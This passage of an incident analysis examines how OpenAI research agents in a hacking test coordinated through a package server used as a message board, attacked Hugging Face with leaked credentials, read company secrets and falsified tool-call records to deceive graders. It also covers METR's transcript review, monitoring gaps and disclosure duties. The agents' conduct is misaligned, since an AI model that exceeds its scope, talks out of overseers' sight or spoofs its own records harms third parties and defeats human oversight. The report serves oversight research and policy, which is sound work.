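| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
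| July 21 | | OpenAI publicly discloses its part in the incident |

Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, apparently without suspecting that it had caused the incident.

### Why the early signals did not stop the tests

On June 27, responders correctly worked out from OpenAI's data that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. A responder then advised that the run could continue. A better detector would not have changed that advice, because the detector had worked and the investigation had found the right cause.

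The response on July 5 was much stronger, but it dealt mainly with the server. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the server software's developer. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May, but this information had not reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

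From then until July 19, the main problem was that nobody read the records. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most of its employees' coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these tests. The transcripts contained plain warnings. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this might be outside the intended scope. OpenAI describes no alert between July 5 and July 19, although the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the middle of that period.

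OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and they differ slightly on how far OpenAI was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should" instead of "could". Both add that this is clear in hindsight. That defence is reasonable for the note an agent left in May, but weaker for June 27, when the responders already knew what the agents were doing.

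OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were so open in their reasoning. But OpenAI had already studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so catching it would be weak evidence of how they would handle other kinds. And a page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests.

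### A rule for stopping

The planned changes suggest that authority was unclear. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On July 19, such a rule could have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before that. (The new rule is for alerts from the reasoning monitors, whereas this one came from the security tool.)

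The rule might also have changed the decision on June 27. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. They would have had to pause the test if the system had given the alert its highest severity rating.

However, false alarms will sometimes stop legitimate research. If only one severe alert in 20 were correct and responders cleared only half of the false ones in time, OpenAI would pause about ten pieces of harmless work for each real problem. That may be acceptable for tests in which agents practise breaking into computers, but staff who see many needless pauses may start to clear alerts too quickly.

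### How METR got access to the transcripts

Outsiders began asking for details within days. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no release date. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue asked OpenAI the next day to release the details of the attack for the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build defences.

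On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The agreement covered activity from June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts the reviewers read were from July 7 or later. They also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

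At first, OpenAI gave investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. A report based on those transcripts alone would have missed most of the attack.

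For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set, though for six of these it could not find the exact action. It concludes that it had well over 95% of the relevant agents, but with a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR puts its coverage of what the agents did on the board at a little over 90%.

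Comparing a set of records with a separate record of the same events is a good way to test whether the set is complete. Here, the messages were recorded separately from the transcripts, so each message with no author in the transcripts revealed a gap in them.

### Using one of the models to investigate the others

Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of them for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans and tampering with transcripts. Other copies of the model read the most relevant passages and wrote summaries. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked selected passages themselves.

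METR acknowledges that it had to rely on this analysis more than it would have liked. In one draft figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent described how an attacker had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding title, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to adopt the point of view of the agent it is reading about.

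GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed. This is less of a concern for the counts of agents and messages than for the judgements about motive, because METR could check many of the counts with ordinary text searches.

### What METR found that OpenAI had not published

OpenAI's accounts do not include the number of agents that took part, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 come from METR. METR also found that joining in was the normal reaction. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% participated. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused because they considered the attack unethical, but METR's numbers suggest that such agents were a small minority.

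METR also looked for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A company that runs many agents together therefore can't count on one of them to report the others.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also discusses the agents' interest in the grader. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many already believed that their tasks had no solution. The motive matters for prevention because better protection of the answers might be enough to stop agents that mainly want answers, but would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how to deceive a grader.

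OpenAI and METR disagree more seriously about whether tampering affected the records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not ask about the difference.

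Both statements could be true if the agents made the tool system return something false and the log accurately stored it. In that case, nobody would have altered the log afterwards, and a hash chain would have passed its checks.

METR saw only obvious, small-scale tests of the technique, and the steps an agent took to set it up remained visible in its transcript, so a monitor that read the whole run could have noticed the preparation. But the first search for deception missed all this tampering. The later search that found the 96 cases missed at least one that METR already knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

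### What METR was not allowed to examine

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' attack on OpenAI's systems after July 13. METR therefore couldn't judge whether the responses on June 27 and July 5 were reasonable, and the public account of those responses comes from OpenAI itself.

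OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It cited intellectual property in limiting METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers can't check this because they can't see the transcripts.

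Critics can fairly object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, supplied the evidence and controlled what outsiders could publish. METR partly concedes this in a footnote. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits, and it praises OpenAI for sharing more data when METR asked.

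METR's terms at OpenAI were better than some others, because it could read the agents' actual transcripts, which is how it discovered the false tool records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that August 2026 report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

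### Judging agents from a company's records

In October 2026, METR proposed using a company's internal records to assess the alignment of its AI models, meaning how far they act as people intend. Assessors would first examine the misbehaviour in the records, then consider whether the records understate the risk.

The Hugging Face incident shows why an assessor needs to check which activity the monitors covered before treating a lack of alerts as evidence that agents behaved well. An assessor who had counted alerts from OpenAI's reasoning monitors in mid-July would have correctly found none from these tests, but only because the monitors weren't running on them.

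Missing transcripts can be just as misleading. Suppose an assessor finds 60 serious violations in transcripts that cover 30% of the relevant activity, roughly the coverage of the first set METR received. If the rest is similar, the total is about 200. The rest may differ, though, because a search for known signs of an attack tends to miss agents that did something unexpected.

Even complete and accurate records cover only what agents have had the opportunity to do. Before the agents discovered that they could communicate, no transcript could have shown hundreds of them attacking another company together. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and an assessor could not have answered it from transcripts alone. The assessor would probably also need experiments, such as giving agents a new opportunity to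 misbehave in a properly isolated environment.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. The July attack strongly supports this view. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, so an assessment tied to release dates would not have covered that model.

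Like the assessors, lawmakers depend on what companies choose to reveal. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### The Medicare breach and the duty to disclose

A company can detect an incident and keep good records of it but still fail to tell the people affected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

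OpenAI was much quicker in July, when it told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection. It had a strong reason to hurry, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. The dates of the Medicare breach don't show whether OpenAI took months to detect it or knew early and reported late. To find out, an investigator would need to know when the first alert came, when someone understood it, and when OpenAI decided to contact the government.

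It is unclear which laws required OpenAI to report either incident. Its technical report on the Hugging Face attack doesn't cite a law as the reason for any of its notices. Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply because it covers high-risk systems, and those duties have not taken effect. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This requirement could cover GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model was never on the market, and the attack would have to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

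California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the incident may meet the first condition. But the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader, and it is debatable whether that met the rest of the definition.

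Australia's data breach law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, and only if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. For the Medicare portal, that would be the public body responsible for the data, not the company whose agent broke in. If that body hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, it could not have assessed the harm or warned anyone until OpenAI told the government in September.
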